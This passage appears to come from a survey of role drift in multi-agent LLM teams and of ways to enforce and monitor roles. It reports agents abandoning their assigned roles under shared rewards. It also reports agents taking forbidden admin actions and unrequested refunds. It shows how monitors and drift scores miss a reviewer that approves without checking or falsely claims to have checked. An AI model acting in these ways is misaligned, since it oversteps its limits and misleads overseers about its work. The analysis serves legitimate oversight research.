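Cao and colleagues also examined how the adapters' weights changed, to see whether the penalty had blocked drift or just slowed all learning. They defined the drift direction as the average weight change during the epochs when drift was strongest, then measured how closely each epoch's change aligned with it. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the decomposition team's alignment was 0.50 without the penalty and −0.06 with it. The retrieval team's was 0.22 without the penalty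 and 0.006 with it.

This shows that the penalty sent training in a different direction, but not that it blocked only drift. The researchers computed the drift direction from the runs without the penalty, so those runs were bound to align with it. That direction also reflects everything the agents learned in those epochs, including good habits. Another result fits the idea that the decomposer had little left to learn. With the penalty, its changes from one epoch to the next were nearly unrelated (0.07), while the retrieval team's shared more of a common direction (0.20).

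All of these models are small and date from 2024. With a stronger solver, the decomposer would gain less reward from supplying the answer itself, so the size of the effect probably won't carry over to teams of current models. The reward would still be the same whichever agent did the work.

### Does drift matter if the answers improve?

A developer might reply that the decomposition team more than doubled its accuracy, and that users want correct answers whether or not the decomposer keeps to its role. On this view, the roles were only a means to correct answers, so if training led to a better way to use the two models, the developer should update the labels and keep the gain.

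Cao and colleagues answer that designers divide a system for reasons that the accuracy score doesn't measure. Their strongest example is the reader. A company that connects a model to its documents usually wants the answers to change when the documents do. On today's questions, memory and documents mostly agree, so a reader that relies on memory scores just as well in a test. When a policy or a price changes, the same reader will keep giving the old answer. The swapped passages imitate this situation, and the reader with the higher accuracy did much worse on them, at 59% against 87%.

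They also argue that a decomposer which solves the problem itself defeats the purpose of sharing sub-questions among several solvers. This argument is weaker for the decomposition team than for tasks with independent parts, because a sub-question that refers to "#1" has to wait for the first answer. Once the decomposer has replaced "#1" with "Pecos County", the solvers could work on all three sub-questions at once. A bigger problem for this team is that if the decomposer can find the answers, the developer may not need the solver.

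They also argue that drift makes a system harder to audit, because nobody can tell whether the team reasoned its way to the answer. The decomposer's drift is easier to spot, since an auditor can see the names in its sub-questions. The reader's "yes" looks the same whether it comes from the passage or from memory, so an auditor would have to change the passage and run the team again to find out which.

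The developer's proposal to update the labels is reasonable if someone has checked what the agents now do and nothing else depends on the old division of roles. It doesn't work for the reader agent, because that agent's role was the reason for having a search program.

### When drift brings no gain

Training can also weaken a role without improving the answers. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies ReMA, an existing system for mathematics in which a "meta-thinking" agent plans and monitors the work and a reasoning agent carries out the steps. Both agents use the same weights with different role prompts, and every turn receives the same credit for the final answer.

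The researchers measured an agent's influence by preventing the model from attending to one of that agent's messages and recording how much the predictions for the next message changed. In a 7-billion-parameter model, both agents had considerable influence before training. During training, the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero. It often left its message blank, or copied or summarised the planner's message, and the planner did nearly all the reasoning. Accuracy on the MATH500 problem set went from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after. Across seven problem sets, the trained team averaged 52.0%, compared with 55.1% for a single agent trained on its own.

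Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training formula, which divides each turn's contribution by the number of turns in the run. Each turn has a weight of 1/2 in a correct run of two turns and 1/4 in a correct run of four, so an otherwise equal message is reinforced twice as strongly in the shorter run. Early in training, runs with blank or copied messages tended to be shorter, so this weighting favoured them. When both runs fail, the larger weight should mean that the shorter run is penalised more, so the bias should favour short runs only when they succeed. Zhang and colleagues say instead that the shorter run is penalised less.

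Removing the division helped but didn't solve the problem. Telling the agents to avoid trivial replies raised accuracy on MATH500 only to 75.6%. The researchers' full method also rewards messages that influence the next one, and rewards the reasoning agent for discarding earlier work when a fresh start helps. Under this method, both agents' influence grew during training, and the average over the seven sets rose to 58.4%. However, the growth in influence doesn't show that the agents kept to their roles, because a reasoning agent that took over the planning would also have a lot of influence.

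### Letting training choose the roles

Some researchers avoid the conflict between reward and role by letting the roles form during training. The cleaners and eaters in *Cleanup* emerged this way, from a shared reward for apples alone, but the agents needed separate weights. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, the team collected an average of 0.1 apples per game when all seven agents shared one adapter, compared with 93 when each had its own. Park and Kwon's planner and executor also did better with separate adapters. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that in MATPO, a system that trains one set of weights as both planner and worker, developers have to balance the two roles carefully or one will dominate.

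The task also matters. One agent could do all the work in the kitchen described earlier. In another version, one side of the kitchen had the ingredients and the other had the pots and the serving window, so every delivered meal showed that the agents had cooperated.

Roles can also emerge in written work. In *LangMARL* (2026), two coding agents without assigned roles both began as general solvers, but over five epochs one shifted its focus to implementation and the other to critical review. This is encouraging because the names "implementer" and "reviewer" would describe observed behaviour, but it is a showcased example rather than a count over many teams.

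Li, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Collaborative Debates with Role Differentiation through Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately train agents to differ from one another. Several models, three in the paper's example, debate a mathematics problem for two rounds. Each has a role embedding, a list of numbers that starts out random and changes with training. The reward depends on how similar a response is to the correct answer. A second training term encourages the models to differ by comparing hidden variables that the system computes from what each model has observed. Another component combines the models' estimated values into one for the team, so that a higher value for one model can't lower the team's value.

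The method usually improved accuracy. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the trained team solved 57 of 100 GSM8K problems, compared with 52 for an ordinary debate and 44 without the term that encourages differences. But with Llama-3-8B, leaving out that term raised the score on competition problems from 19% to 28%.

Li and colleagues don't report which roles the models ended up with. Their role prompts contain advice such as sticking to one's point of view, which describes a way of debating rather than a job. The accuracy results can't show whether the models divided the work, since three solvers that make different mistakes would also do better in a vote. A system can satisfy a training term that compares internal numbers even if its agents all do the same work, as with Zhou and colleagues' training for role clarity.

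*ExRole* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) starts from agents' behaviour and names the roles afterwards. The system describes each turn in earlier team runs by 30 numbers, including how often the agent had searched, answered and found useful evidence. A small network learns to predict from these numbers what the agent will do next and how well the run will end, and a clustering program groups turns that the network represents in similar ways. Fixed rules then give each group a name and an instruction. A group with many early searches tends to be named "Researcher", and a group with late, well-supported answers tends to be named "Verifier". New teams receive these roles and train further.

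The table shows how often three-agent teams gave exactly the right answer, depending on where their roles came from.

| Source of the roles | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| No roles | 20.0% | 38.0% |
| Written by hand | 13.0% | 31.5% |
| Random role prompts | 16.5% | 36.0% |
| Learned roles, given to the wrong agents | 8.5% | 42.3% |
| Learned roles | 31.5% | 49.0% |

The learned roles did best on both sets of questions, and the handwritten ones did worse than having no roles. It's unclear how much of this is due to the roles. Liu, Han and colleagues say that all the teams used the same underlying model, but they describe the training objective as shared by the versions with learned roles, so the other teams may not have had the same training. The reward also covered much more than the final answer. It went up for new and supporting evidence and for a well-grounded decision by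 the verifier, and down for premature answers. The roles responsible for these behaviours were therefore rewarded directly, unlike the reader and the decomposer.

To check whether the role names predict behaviour, the researchers also changed the speaking order and moved the roles between agents without further training. Knowing an agent's role improved predictions of its next action by about 19%, on a measure that penalises confident mistakes, even after accounting for which agent it was and when it spoke. The Researcher searched in 97% of cases, the Analyst in 86% and the Verifier in 61%. The names therefore correspond to different behaviour, but even the Verifier searched more often than it did anything else.

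## Can a system force agents to keep to their roles?

Role Anchor, the training penalty described above, is meant to change the agent. A designer can also leave the model unchanged and put limits in the software around it, much as some of the older organisational models had rules that no agent could break. The strictest limits give an agent nowhere to write a forbidden message. Looser ones restrict the tools that come with a role, rewrite messages that seem to fall outside the role, or only score those messages.

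### A form with no place for an answer

Yang and colleagues built another version of their mathematics team in which each agent fills in a form. The planner's form has no field for a final answer. The executor receives the problem and the completed plan, and fills in a derivation and an answer. The reviewer gives a verdict, marks the passage it objects to and writes a critique. Its form has no answer field either, so when it accepts the executor's answer, the software copies that answer word for word. If an output doesn't fit the form or goes outside the agent's role, the software asks the agent to try again, and the run ends if the agent runs out of attempts.

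The planner stated no answers with any of the three models. This was an improvement only for gpt-oss, which had a rate of 18% in the first cycle with ordinary role prompts. Gemma-4 and Llama-3.3 were already at zero in that cycle.

Even with the forms, the language model that judged whether the agents divided the work found no division in 7% to 19% of the sampled first cycles, depending on which model the agents used. With ordinary role prompts, it had found some division in every sampled cycle. The sample had only 73 cycles from the version with forms, so each percentage comes from a handful of cases. That is too few to conclude that the forms made the division worse, but they clearly didn't guarantee one.

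The form prevents a planner from giving an answer but not from calculating, so the planner can still leave the executor with only a sum to do, as it can with role prompts. Yang and colleagues had hoped the forms would stop planners from calculating almost entirely. They report that this failed, and they instead tested whether planners stated answers.

### Runs that never finish

Between 8% and 17% of the runs with forms ended because an agent ran out of attempts. In every other version of the team, at most 2.5% of runs failed to finish. The table compares the forms with ordinary role prompts, first counting unfinished runs as wrong and then excluding them.

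| Model | Runs that never finished | Change in accuracy, unfinished runs wrong | Change in accuracy, unfinished runs left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4 | 8.0% | −2.3 points | +1.9 points |
| gpt-oss | 9.9% | −0.5 points | +3.6 points |
| Llama-3.3 | 17.0% | +1.8 points | +4.5 points |

Yang and colleagues decided before collecting the data to count unfinished runs as wrong. Under that rule, gemma-4 lost accuracy, and the changes in the other two models could be due to chance. Without the unfinished runs, all three models show a statistically significant gain in accuracy.

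An invented example shows how this can happen. Two versions of a team attempt the same 100 problems. The version with role prompts solves 85. The version with forms solves 83 and never finishes eight of the others. If the version with role prompts solved four of those eight, excluding them from both counts leaves it with 81 of 92 (88%), compared with 83 of 92 (90%) for the version with forms. The version with forms now scores higher because the count excludes eight failures that the forms caused.

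The study's main planned test found no statistically significant difference between models after correction for multiple comparisons, so the fact that the apparent gains are also largest for the weakest model is not good evidence that strict formats help weak models most. For the comparisons that involve Llama-3.3, though, the sample was too small to rule out a difference.

The more favorable count could still interest a developer who has another way to solve the problems left by unfinished runs, such as giving them to the version with role prompts. In the invented example, the two versions together would solve 87 problems. Yang and colleagues didn't test this combination.

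The forms did help Llama-3.3 teams recover from a wrong first answer, raising their recovery rate from 1.4% to 13.9%. The increases for gemma-4 and gpt-oss were too uncertain to establish an effect. A likely reason for the improvement is that the reviewer approved more answers. In runs with a wrong first answer, Llama-3.3's reviewer approved 1.84 answers per run with forms and 0.32 with role prompts. The benefit may therefore have come from less strict review rather than a clearer division of labour.

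Some of the harm may also come from how the forms were set up. The executor in this version couldn't see the team's shared history. When the researchers restored its access on 400 problems, gemma-4's accuracy rose by 4.5 points, mostly because fewer runs aborted, but gpt-oss didn't improve. They had also stopped an early trial after 121 runs because 74% of the rejected outputs were forms cut off by the model's length limit. If they had continued, they would have blamed enforcement for a problem that a longer limit could fix.

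### The price of a strict plan

Strict formats can hurt performance even when a single agent uses them. In Orogat and colleagues' tests of written plans on ten models, the structured plan that CrewAI requests lowered accuracy by up to 32 points compared with no plan. The researchers counted formatting failures separately from reasoning errors and attribute the loss to formatting.

The 32-point loss is the worst case, and CrewAI's format isn't meant to keep a planner from solving the problem. The result is still relevant to role enforcement because any form adds a second task to the agent's work. An agent can plan well and still fail because it misplaced a bracket. In the team with forms, the weakest of the three models also broke the format most often.

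### Tools that come with a role

Software can limit what an agent does without prescribing how it writes. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) describe Skilder, their employer's product. An agent starts with a short list of roles it may take on in that session. When it picks one, it gets access to that role's instructions and tools. Every tool call must go through Skilder, which refuses calls to tools outside the roles the agent has taken on.

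The researchers tested a simulation of this system with six models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In one scenario, a user gets ordinary support and then asks the agent to delete some accounts, claiming a manager has approved it verbally. In another, a user demands an immediate refund of $1,200. The agent should refund nothing and pass the request to someone with more authority. Skilder limits the support role to refunds of $500. The researchers ran each arrangement in the table 60 times per scenario.

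| Arrangement | Runs with a forbidden admin action | Refund request handled correctly | Software limit on refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with every tool | 23 | 3 | No |
| Team of specialists | 3 | 57 | No |
| Team without the specialists this user may not use | 0 | 54 | No |
| Skilder | 0 | 48 | $500 |

The specialists' role prompts prevented most of the harm in the first scenario. But the coordinator still passed the request to the system administrator agent in 30 runs, and a forbidden action went through in three of them. Removing that agent from the team worked as well as Skilder did. The protection came from making the tools unreachable, which a designer can do in either system.

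In the refund scenario, Skilder had the only hard limit but handled the request correctly less often than either team. In nine runs, the agent made an unrequested refund of $500, which the limit allowed. In three others, it made no refund but failed to escalate the request properly. Stettler and colleagues emphasise that no refund above $500 went through in any of the 60 runs, but only one agent tried to make one, so the limit was really tested only once. A fixed rule in software needs less testing than a model's judgment, but a result of 60 out of 60 still makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

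Another scenario tested a company policy that allowed a refund only after the agent had opened a ticket and the customer had declined first an extension and then a credit. With instructions alone, agents using Skilder paid too early in 5 of 30 runs. When the software blocked refunds until the earlier steps were recorded, none did. The number of successful runs didn't rise, going from 25 to 24, because some agents couldn't recover after a refusal. For the agent with every tool, the same block raised the number of successful runs from 20 to 27. Such a block reliably prevents the forbidden action, but whether it helps with the task depends on what the model does after being refused.

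Permissions are better at enforcing roles that involve actions, such as paying or deleting, than roles that consist mainly of writing. A reviewer that may not edit a file can put a complete replacement in its comments, and the executor can paste it in. The log would correctly show that the reviewer made no edits, even though the reviewer had written the code.

### Contracts for the list of roles

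Software can also check a team's composition. Ge and Guo (2026), in *Roles with Rails*, present SERO, a system that adds roles to a pool and removes them as it learns which ones are useful. Each role has a card with fields for its type, its capabilities and how it communicates. SERO makes a change only if the team then scores better on the task and the pool still satisfies five contracts:

- at least one role covers each required capability;
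- the chosen agents can pass messages to one another in a workable order;
- a place remains for a validator when the system uses one;
- one protected agent always produces the final answer;
- that answer has the format the application needs.

These contracts apply to the cards. SERO can block a change that would remove a required validator, but a validator that approves everything still satisfies the contract. The requirement for a better score might eventually expose such an agent, since SERO estimates a role's value partly by running the team without that role.

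Ge and Guo tested the system on planning, on mathematics and physics, and on questions about tables. Its average score was 1.5 points above the best alternative with GPT-4o-mini and 5.5 points above with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but 0.7 points below with Qwen3-8B, where a fixed, hand-designed team did better.

The contracts account for only a small part of this. Removing role protection lowered scores by 1.0 to 1.6 points. On two of the three sets of tasks, that is about as much as the full system's results varied between runs. Ignoring the estimates of each role's value lowered scores on the planning tasks by 10 to 13 points. SERO is therefore better evidence for choosing agents by their past contribution than for using contracts.

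### Rewriting messages to fit the role

Agent Trajectory Control (ATC), which Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026), in *ATC*, developed, works on messages during a run. Before a message reaches the rest of the team, ATC calculates how far it departs from the sender's role. It starts with an embedding of the message and its context, z. From descriptions and examples of each role, the researchers derive up to 16 directions that together form the role's space. The score, which they call role-drift energy, has four terms:

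E = D_out + D_leak + 0.5 · D_ling + 0.75 · D_logic

The table explains the terms and gives their averages from a pilot study in which annotators sorted messages by whether each one kept to the role or drifted from it.

| Term | What it measures | Kept to the role | Drifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| D_out | Squared length of the part of z outside the sender's role space | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| D_leak | Squared length of the part of z inside the other roles' spaces | 0.11 | 0.49 |
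| D_ling | Speech acts the role may not perform, such as delegating, weighted by a classifier's confidence | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| D_logic | Prohibited things the message does, plus required things it fails to do | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| E | Weighted total | 0.36 | 1.47 |

Suppose there are only two roles, planner and verifier, each with one direction, and the directions are at right angles. A verifier's message has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), where the first number is the component along the planner's direction and the second is the component along the verifier's. The component outside the verifier's space is 0.8, so D_out is 0.8² = 0.64. That component lies entirely in the planner's space, so D_leak is also 0.64.

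In the pilot, the two measures had a correlation of 0.76. Maliha and colleagues take this as a sign that agents drift towards one another's roles and not just away from their own. But part of the correlation may follow from the geometry. All the embeddings have the same length, so when less of a message's embedding lies in its own role's space, more is left over for the other roles' spaces.

ATC then computes a target, the point z′ in the sender's role space that minimises

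|z′ − z|² + λ · |Qz′|²

where Qz′ is the part of z′ inside the other roles' spaces and λ is 0.5. The first term keeps the target close to the original message, and the second keeps it away from other roles. In the two-role example, the target is (0, 0.6). A language model rewrites the message to fit the target and the role's rules while preserving its intent.

The standard version of ATC rewrites every message, whatever its score. A version that uses less compute rewrites only messages that score above a threshold. Both versions score the rewritten message before releasing it, but the published procedure has no step for withholding it if the score is still high.

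### What the rewriting achieved

Maliha and colleagues compared ATC with seven alternatives on three sets of tasks, using three kinds of team. ATC had the highest task score in all nine combinations, 5.4 to 9.6 points above the best alternative. The table shows results for workplace tasks, with twelve agents running on at least five families of models. An automated judge decided whether each message fit its sender's role.

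| Version | Task success | Messages judged to keep to the role | Average drift score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role prompts only | 59.2% | 67.4% | 0.41 |
| Fixed workflow | 66.8% | 78.2% | 0.29 |
| ATC, messages above 0.50 rewritten | 71.3% | 85.1% | 0.21 |
| ATC, messages above 0.20 rewritten | 75.6% | 92.1% | 0.13 |
| ATC, every message rewritten | 76.4% | 93.5% | 0.11 |

When the researchers asked an agent to do another agent's job, ATC succeeded in 70.8% of tasks, compared with 57.9% for the fixed workflow.

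Task success is the most important of these results because ATC's rewriting directly aims to lower the drift score. But it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from agents keeping to their roles. Rewriting gives a model a second chance to improve each message, and the study has no comparison in which a model revises messages without being told about roles. With scoring but no rewriting, success was still 69.7%, ten points higher than with no correction at all. It is hard to see why scoring a message would help if the message doesn't change.

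The reported number of model calls is also hard to reconcile with the procedure, unless it leaves out some of the rewriting. Rewriting every message should need about one extra call per message, but the average rose only from 12.4 calls per task with role prompts to 15.2 with ATC.

Rewriting can also remove something useful. Maliha and colleagues examined 100 messages in which two roles legitimately overlapped and found harmful corrections in 5.6% of cases. The rate was 18.4% with λ at 2 instead of 0.5. An agent that notices a serious error outside its area should probably mention it, so a strict penalty for overlap could make a team less safe.

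### What a low drift score can miss

Unlike Zhou and colleagues' role clarity score, ATC's drift score uses a fixed embedding model and checks for specific prohibited acts. But it still depends on what a message appears to do.

In one of the paper's examples, a verifier starts to give other agents instructions, as a planner would. In the corrected message, it says that the plan needs verification and that it will check the retrieval step and the evidence. The new message sounds like a verifier, and the score falls, but rewriting the message doesn't verify anything, and the verifier may never do the checks it promised.

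A very low score may even be a warning sign. Messages averaged 0.11 with ATC, well below the 0.36 average for pilot messages that annotators had judged to fit their roles. One possible explanation is that the rewriting makes messages sound more like their roles than ordinary good work does. However, the samples differ, and Maliha and colleagues caution against treating the pilot averages as limits for the later results.

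A designer could also use the score as a monitor, without any rewriting. ATC keeps a running total for each agent, in which the weight of a message falls by 5% with every turn. This total can rise even when the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. An agent that scores 0.36 on every turn has a total of about 2.9 after 10 turns and 6.6 after 50.

### The limits of outside constraints

These constraints all limit what an agent writes or what it can access, but they don't control what reasoning it does or skips. The invented counting team shows what agents can still do under each constraint.

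| Constraint | What the software can guarantee | What the team could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Form without an answer field | The planner has no field in which to submit an answer | The planner writes the whole calculation as a step |
| Permissions by role | The reviewer can't use tools it doesn't have | The reviewer approves without checking |
| Contracts for the list of roles | The team keeps an agent of the required type | The reviewer approves without checking |
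| Rewriting | A model revises the message before release | The reviewer promises a check and never makes it |
| Drift score | A record of how closely each message resembled the role | The reviewer falsely claims to have checked, and scores well |

A designer can get closer to enforcing a check by restricting what the reviewer sees. The software could hide the executor's answer until the reviewer has submitted its own, then compare the two. The reviewer could no longer approve 53 just by repeating it. But it would then be a second solver, and if it ran on the same model as the executor, it might count the same numbers twice.

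## What can an overseer conclude from role labels?

An overseer who sees a planner, an executor and a reviewer in a system diagram may conclude, without reading any messages, that a second agent checked the answer, that this check was independent, that a calculation error is the executor's fault, and that the reviewer poses little risk because it only reads and comments. Each conclusion depends on facts that aren't in the diagram.

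### Did the reviewer check, and did it check independently?

An approval in the log shows that the reviewer agent ran and approved the answer. To conclude that it checked anything, an overseer needs a trace of the work, such as a recalculation or test output. Even a real check may miss errors or fail to change the answer. In the mathematics team that Yang, Jiang and colleagues studied, the reviewer approved a quarter of the wrong answers it saw, and the executor often kept its answer after a sound objection.

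An overseer can measure how well a reviewer agent catches mistakes by giving it answers with known errors and counting how many it rejects. The test should also include correct answers, since a reviewer that rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

Whether the check is independent depends on how much the reviewer's mistakes overlap with the executor's. If each would get 20 of 100 questions wrong alone, a reviewer whose mistakes are independent could catch about 16 of the executor's 20 errors, while one that fails on the same questions would catch none. The diagram looks the same in both cases. Shared mistakes are a particular concern when the agents run on the same model, since Patel found that such agents reason similarly even with different role prompts. A reviewer may also adopt the executor's answer if it reads that answer before working out its own.

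### Where errors begin in a pipeline

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, followed answers to 673 multiple-choice questions through a planner, an executor and a critic. The questions came from three benchmarks: PythonIO (programming), LogiQA (logic) and AGIEval (standardised exams). GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 2.5 Pro filled the three roles in eight configurations, some using one model throughout and others mixing models.

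The planner, executor and critic each answer the question in turn, and each sees the earlier answers. The labels therefore indicate the order in which the agents answer, and the team has functional collapse by design. Barrak compares every answer with the answer key, counting a repair when an agent corrects the previous agent's answer and a harm when it makes a correct answer wrong. If the final answer is wrong, Barrak attributes the error to the critic if the executor was right, to the executor if only the planner was right, and to the planner if neither was.

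Barrak reports each model's repair and harm rates as averages over all the experiments. But the counts calculated from these rates fit only AGIEval, and they add up exactly to that benchmark's number of wrong final answers. The table shows these counts for all eight configurations, which made 2,104 runs in total.

| Agent | Wrong answers received | Corrected | Correct answers made wrong | Wrong answers passed on |
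|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | – | – | – | 377 |
| Executor | 377 | 101 | 11 | 287 |
| Critic | 287 | 78 | 19 | 228 |

The executors and the critics each corrected about 27% of the wrong answers they received. The published repair rates are much lower because they are shares of all runs, including runs with nothing to repair. Claude's rate of 10% as executor, the highest in the study, represents 79 repairs in 789 runs.

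By Barrak's rule, the planner was responsible for at least 198 of the 228 wrong final answers, or 87%. Barrak concludes that the planner has the most influence on whether the pipeline fails. But the rule makes this result more likely. When a question is so hard that all three agents get it wrong, the rule assigns responsibility to the planner because it answered first, even though the executor and the critic had the same chance to get it right.

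The choice of planner also mattered less than this share suggests, because a weak planner lowered the score only slightly when a strong model came last. On AGIEval, GPT-4o's first answer was wrong 40.5% of the time and Gemini's 7.4%. Yet the pipeline with GPT-4o first, Claude second and Gemini last scored 90.9%, while the reverse order scored 92.4%, the same as Gemini alone.

### What structured handoffs changed

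Barrak also tested simple pipelines, in which each agent received only the question and the current answer and passed on a single letter. In the structured version, the software validated each agent's output and passed it on in a consistent format. Structured handoffs raised accuracy in 17 of the 24 combinations of configuration and benchmark, left it unchanged in 2 and lowered it in 5. The changes ranged from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 36.2.

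Three copies of Claude on PythonIO had the largest gain, from 61.4% to 97.6%. Most of this gain can't be due to handoffs, because Claude, as planner in the structured pipelines, got 96.1% of its first answers right before any other agent had passed it anything. Working alone, it scored only 53.5% on the same questions. Something else about the structured version, perhaps the prompt or the answer format, must have helped.

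Handoffs probably did matter in another pipeline, where Gemini was the planner and executor and GPT-4o was the critic. Gemini alone answered 99.2% of the PythonIO questions correctly, but the simple version of this pipeline scored 71.7%, close to GPT-4o's 69.3% alone. GPT-4o almost certainly replaced many correct answers with wrong ones, so most of the errors began with the critic. The structured version scored 98.4%, probably because GPT-4o kept more of the answers it received, which made the team more accurate but made GPT-4o a less independent check.

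Barrak's method of tracing errors needs the correct answer to every question. An overseer of a live system rarely has those answers. Barrak suggests substitutes such as software tests or verifier agents, but if the substitute is an agent called "verifier", the overseer again has to find out whether it actually verifies.

### Finding the agent responsible for a failure

Without an answer key for each step, someone has to judge from the log where the run went wrong. Qi and colleagues note that doing this by hand becomes impractical as runs get longer, because an invented fact or a wrong tool call can pass through many messages before anyone sees its effect.

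*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced a benchmark for automating the work, Who&When. A method receives the log of a failed run and has to name the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ(i) be the run that would have followed if the agent acting at step i had acted correctly. The decisive step is then

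i* = min { i : Z(τ(i)) = 0 }

and the responsible agent is the one that acted at step i*.

Experts labeled the benchmark by judging what would have happened and reaching a consensus over several rounds. A method's score therefore measures how often it agrees with the experts, who may be wrong.

The best recent results come from EMFA, a method that Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) present in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. EMFA starts from the step where the failure became visible and works backwards through the steps whose information fed into it. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat the same thing without progress. From these it selects up to four candidate steps, and a language model judges whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure.

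The table compares EMFA with CHIEF, its closest competitor, and with the 2025 approach of showing a model the whole log at once. The benchmark has 58 logs from a hand-designed team and 126 from teams that an algorithm put together.

| Method | Right agent, hand-designed | Right step, hand-designed | Right agent, algorithm's teams | Right step, algorithm's teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
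| Whole log at once (2025) | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| CHIEF (2026) | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| EMFA (2026) | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

These methods have improved a great deal in a year, but a developer who relied on EMFA would still blame the wrong agent in a quarter to a third of cases. In the logs from the hand-designed team, EMFA also identified the right agent but the wrong step 41% of the time, which would lead the developer to change that agent's prompt for the wrong reason.

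Small differences between the methods mean little. EMFA found the step in just two more of the hand-designed team's 58 logs than CHIEF did. Liao and colleagues obtained their main results with GPT-4o, and three newer open models did worse on both sets of logs. They didn't run EMFA on a leading 2026 model, so better results may already be possible.

The task may also not have a single right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that people can reasonably blame different steps for the same failure. It reports that models do well when researchers sample their answers several times and score them against this range of views. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) keeps a single correct step but also reports how often a method comes within a fixed distance of it. Both tests are more lenient than Who&When's. They suit an overseer deciding which part of a long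 log to read first, but they don't justify replacing an agent based on one verdict.

### Why job titles are a poor guide to blame

A calculation error in a team's answer may not come from the executor, even though calculating is the executor's job. Suppose the planner in the invented counting team oversteps its role and writes "33 + 20 − 6 = 49". The executor repeats 49 and the reviewer approves it. A developer who relies on the role labels will blame the executor and give it a stronger model. The same error can then happen again, because the executor copies the planner's result instead of calculating.

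Under the definition in Who&When, the planner is responsible for the failure because its message contains the earliest error whose correction would have saved the run. But the executor and the reviewer could each have prevented the wrong answer by doing what their contracts required, which was to carry out the calculation and to check the working, respectively. The developer can use the log to find which agent introduced the error and fix the calculation, but fixing the check means finding which agents neglected their duties, and that requires the contracts as well as the log.

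Choosing the earliest error tends to shift blame towards agents that act early, as in Barrak's pipeline. An overseer who sees only the earliest error could repeatedly blame the planner and never notice that the reviewer approved every one of those failures.

EMFA has rules for some of these cases. For example, when one agent faithfully follows another's wrong plan, the rules distinguish the agent that wrote the plan from the agent that executed it. In a team whose agents overstep their roles, this works only if the method uses the content of each message to identify who wrote the plan. If it assumed that the agent named "planner" wrote it, it would make the same mistake as the developer.

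### Monitors that learn what is normal

An overseer may want to detect a departure before it causes a failure. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that learns what a team's normal runs look like. For each application, it trains on more than 2,000 normal runs, using measurements such as running time and number of tool calls, along with embeddings of the agents' writing. A small neural network learns to compress and reconstruct these data. It reconstructs familiar patterns well, so a large error suggests that something unusual has happened.

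The researchers tested the monitor on sets of 200 runs, half normal and half containing a failure they had induced, such as invented facts, bias or the effects of malicious instructions. On average, the version that combines both kinds of data caught 77% of the failures and raised a false alarm on 27% of normal runs. It took about 0.06 seconds to make a decision, compared with at least 8 seconds for the language models tested as judges.

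In practice, failures seldom make up half of all runs, and false alarms matter more when failures are rare. If 100 of 10,000 runs contain a failure, a monitor with these rates would catch 77 of them and raise about 2,640 false alarms. Solomon and colleagues add a language model that reviews the alarms and removes about 60% of the false ones. More than 1,000 false alarms would still remain, and the reviewing model might also dismiss some real failures.

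The figures are weak evidence about role departures specifically, because the main results average one induced failure, in which an agent abandons its responsibilities, with two others. The monitor also compares agents with their own past behaviour, not with their contracts. If the reviewer approved everything without checking during the training runs, that behaviour counts as normal and should not trigger an alarm. The monitor might raise an alarm if the reviewer began to check. Solomon and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not focus on failures of verification, which an overseer who relies on a reviewer most needs to catch.

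### Monitors that start from the task

*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compares an agent's behaviour with what the user authorised. Its monitor, RGE, watches a single agent. "Role" here means the actions the task allows, not a job title. A user who asks an agent to fix one setting has not authorised it to inspect the whole configuration, even if every command it uses is legitimate.

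Before the run, a language model derives from the task what the agent has to accomplish and what would count as evidence that it has done so. At each step, the model describes the agent's action in a fixed set of fields, and ordinary software converts these into three deviations between 0 and 1. They measure whether the agent has left its role (r), its goal (g) or the available evidence (e). The software combines them into a score:

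u = α_r·r + α_g·g + α_e·e + 0.25·φ

The three weights α add up to 1. The term φ is zero unless all three deviations exceed 0.4. When they do, the software rescales each deviation from the range 0.4 to 1 onto the range 0 to 1, and φ is the geometric mean of the results. If all three deviations are 0.7, each rescaled value is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, so φ is 0.5 and u is 0.7 + 0.125 = 0.825. The monitor also keeps a running total of u, so several small departures can together trigger an alarm.

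He and colleagues tested RGE on 248 runs of desktop, finance and medical-records tasks. With the two larger of three models doing the interpretation, its F1 score was above 93% on every set of tasks for detecting drift, in which an agent starts properly and then leaves its task. It raised no alarm on at least 95.8% of the normal runs in each set, while one of the systems they adapted for comparison raised alarms on all but 3.4% of normal runs. But there were only 80 normal runs in total, so one or two more false alarms would change the percentages noticeably. The runs also averaged only about eight steps, which is short for work on "long-horizon" agents.

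RGE did much worse on what He and colleagues call pseudo-consistency, in which an agent appears to be doing the task but leaves required work undone, relies on weak evidence or continues after the task is finished. Its F1 score ranged from 0% to 98.4% across combinations of task and model, with a median of 18.2%. The best results came from desktop tasks, where a completed action usually changes something the monitor can see. In finance and medical records, the agent mostly reads and reasons, so a genuine check and a superficial one can look the same.

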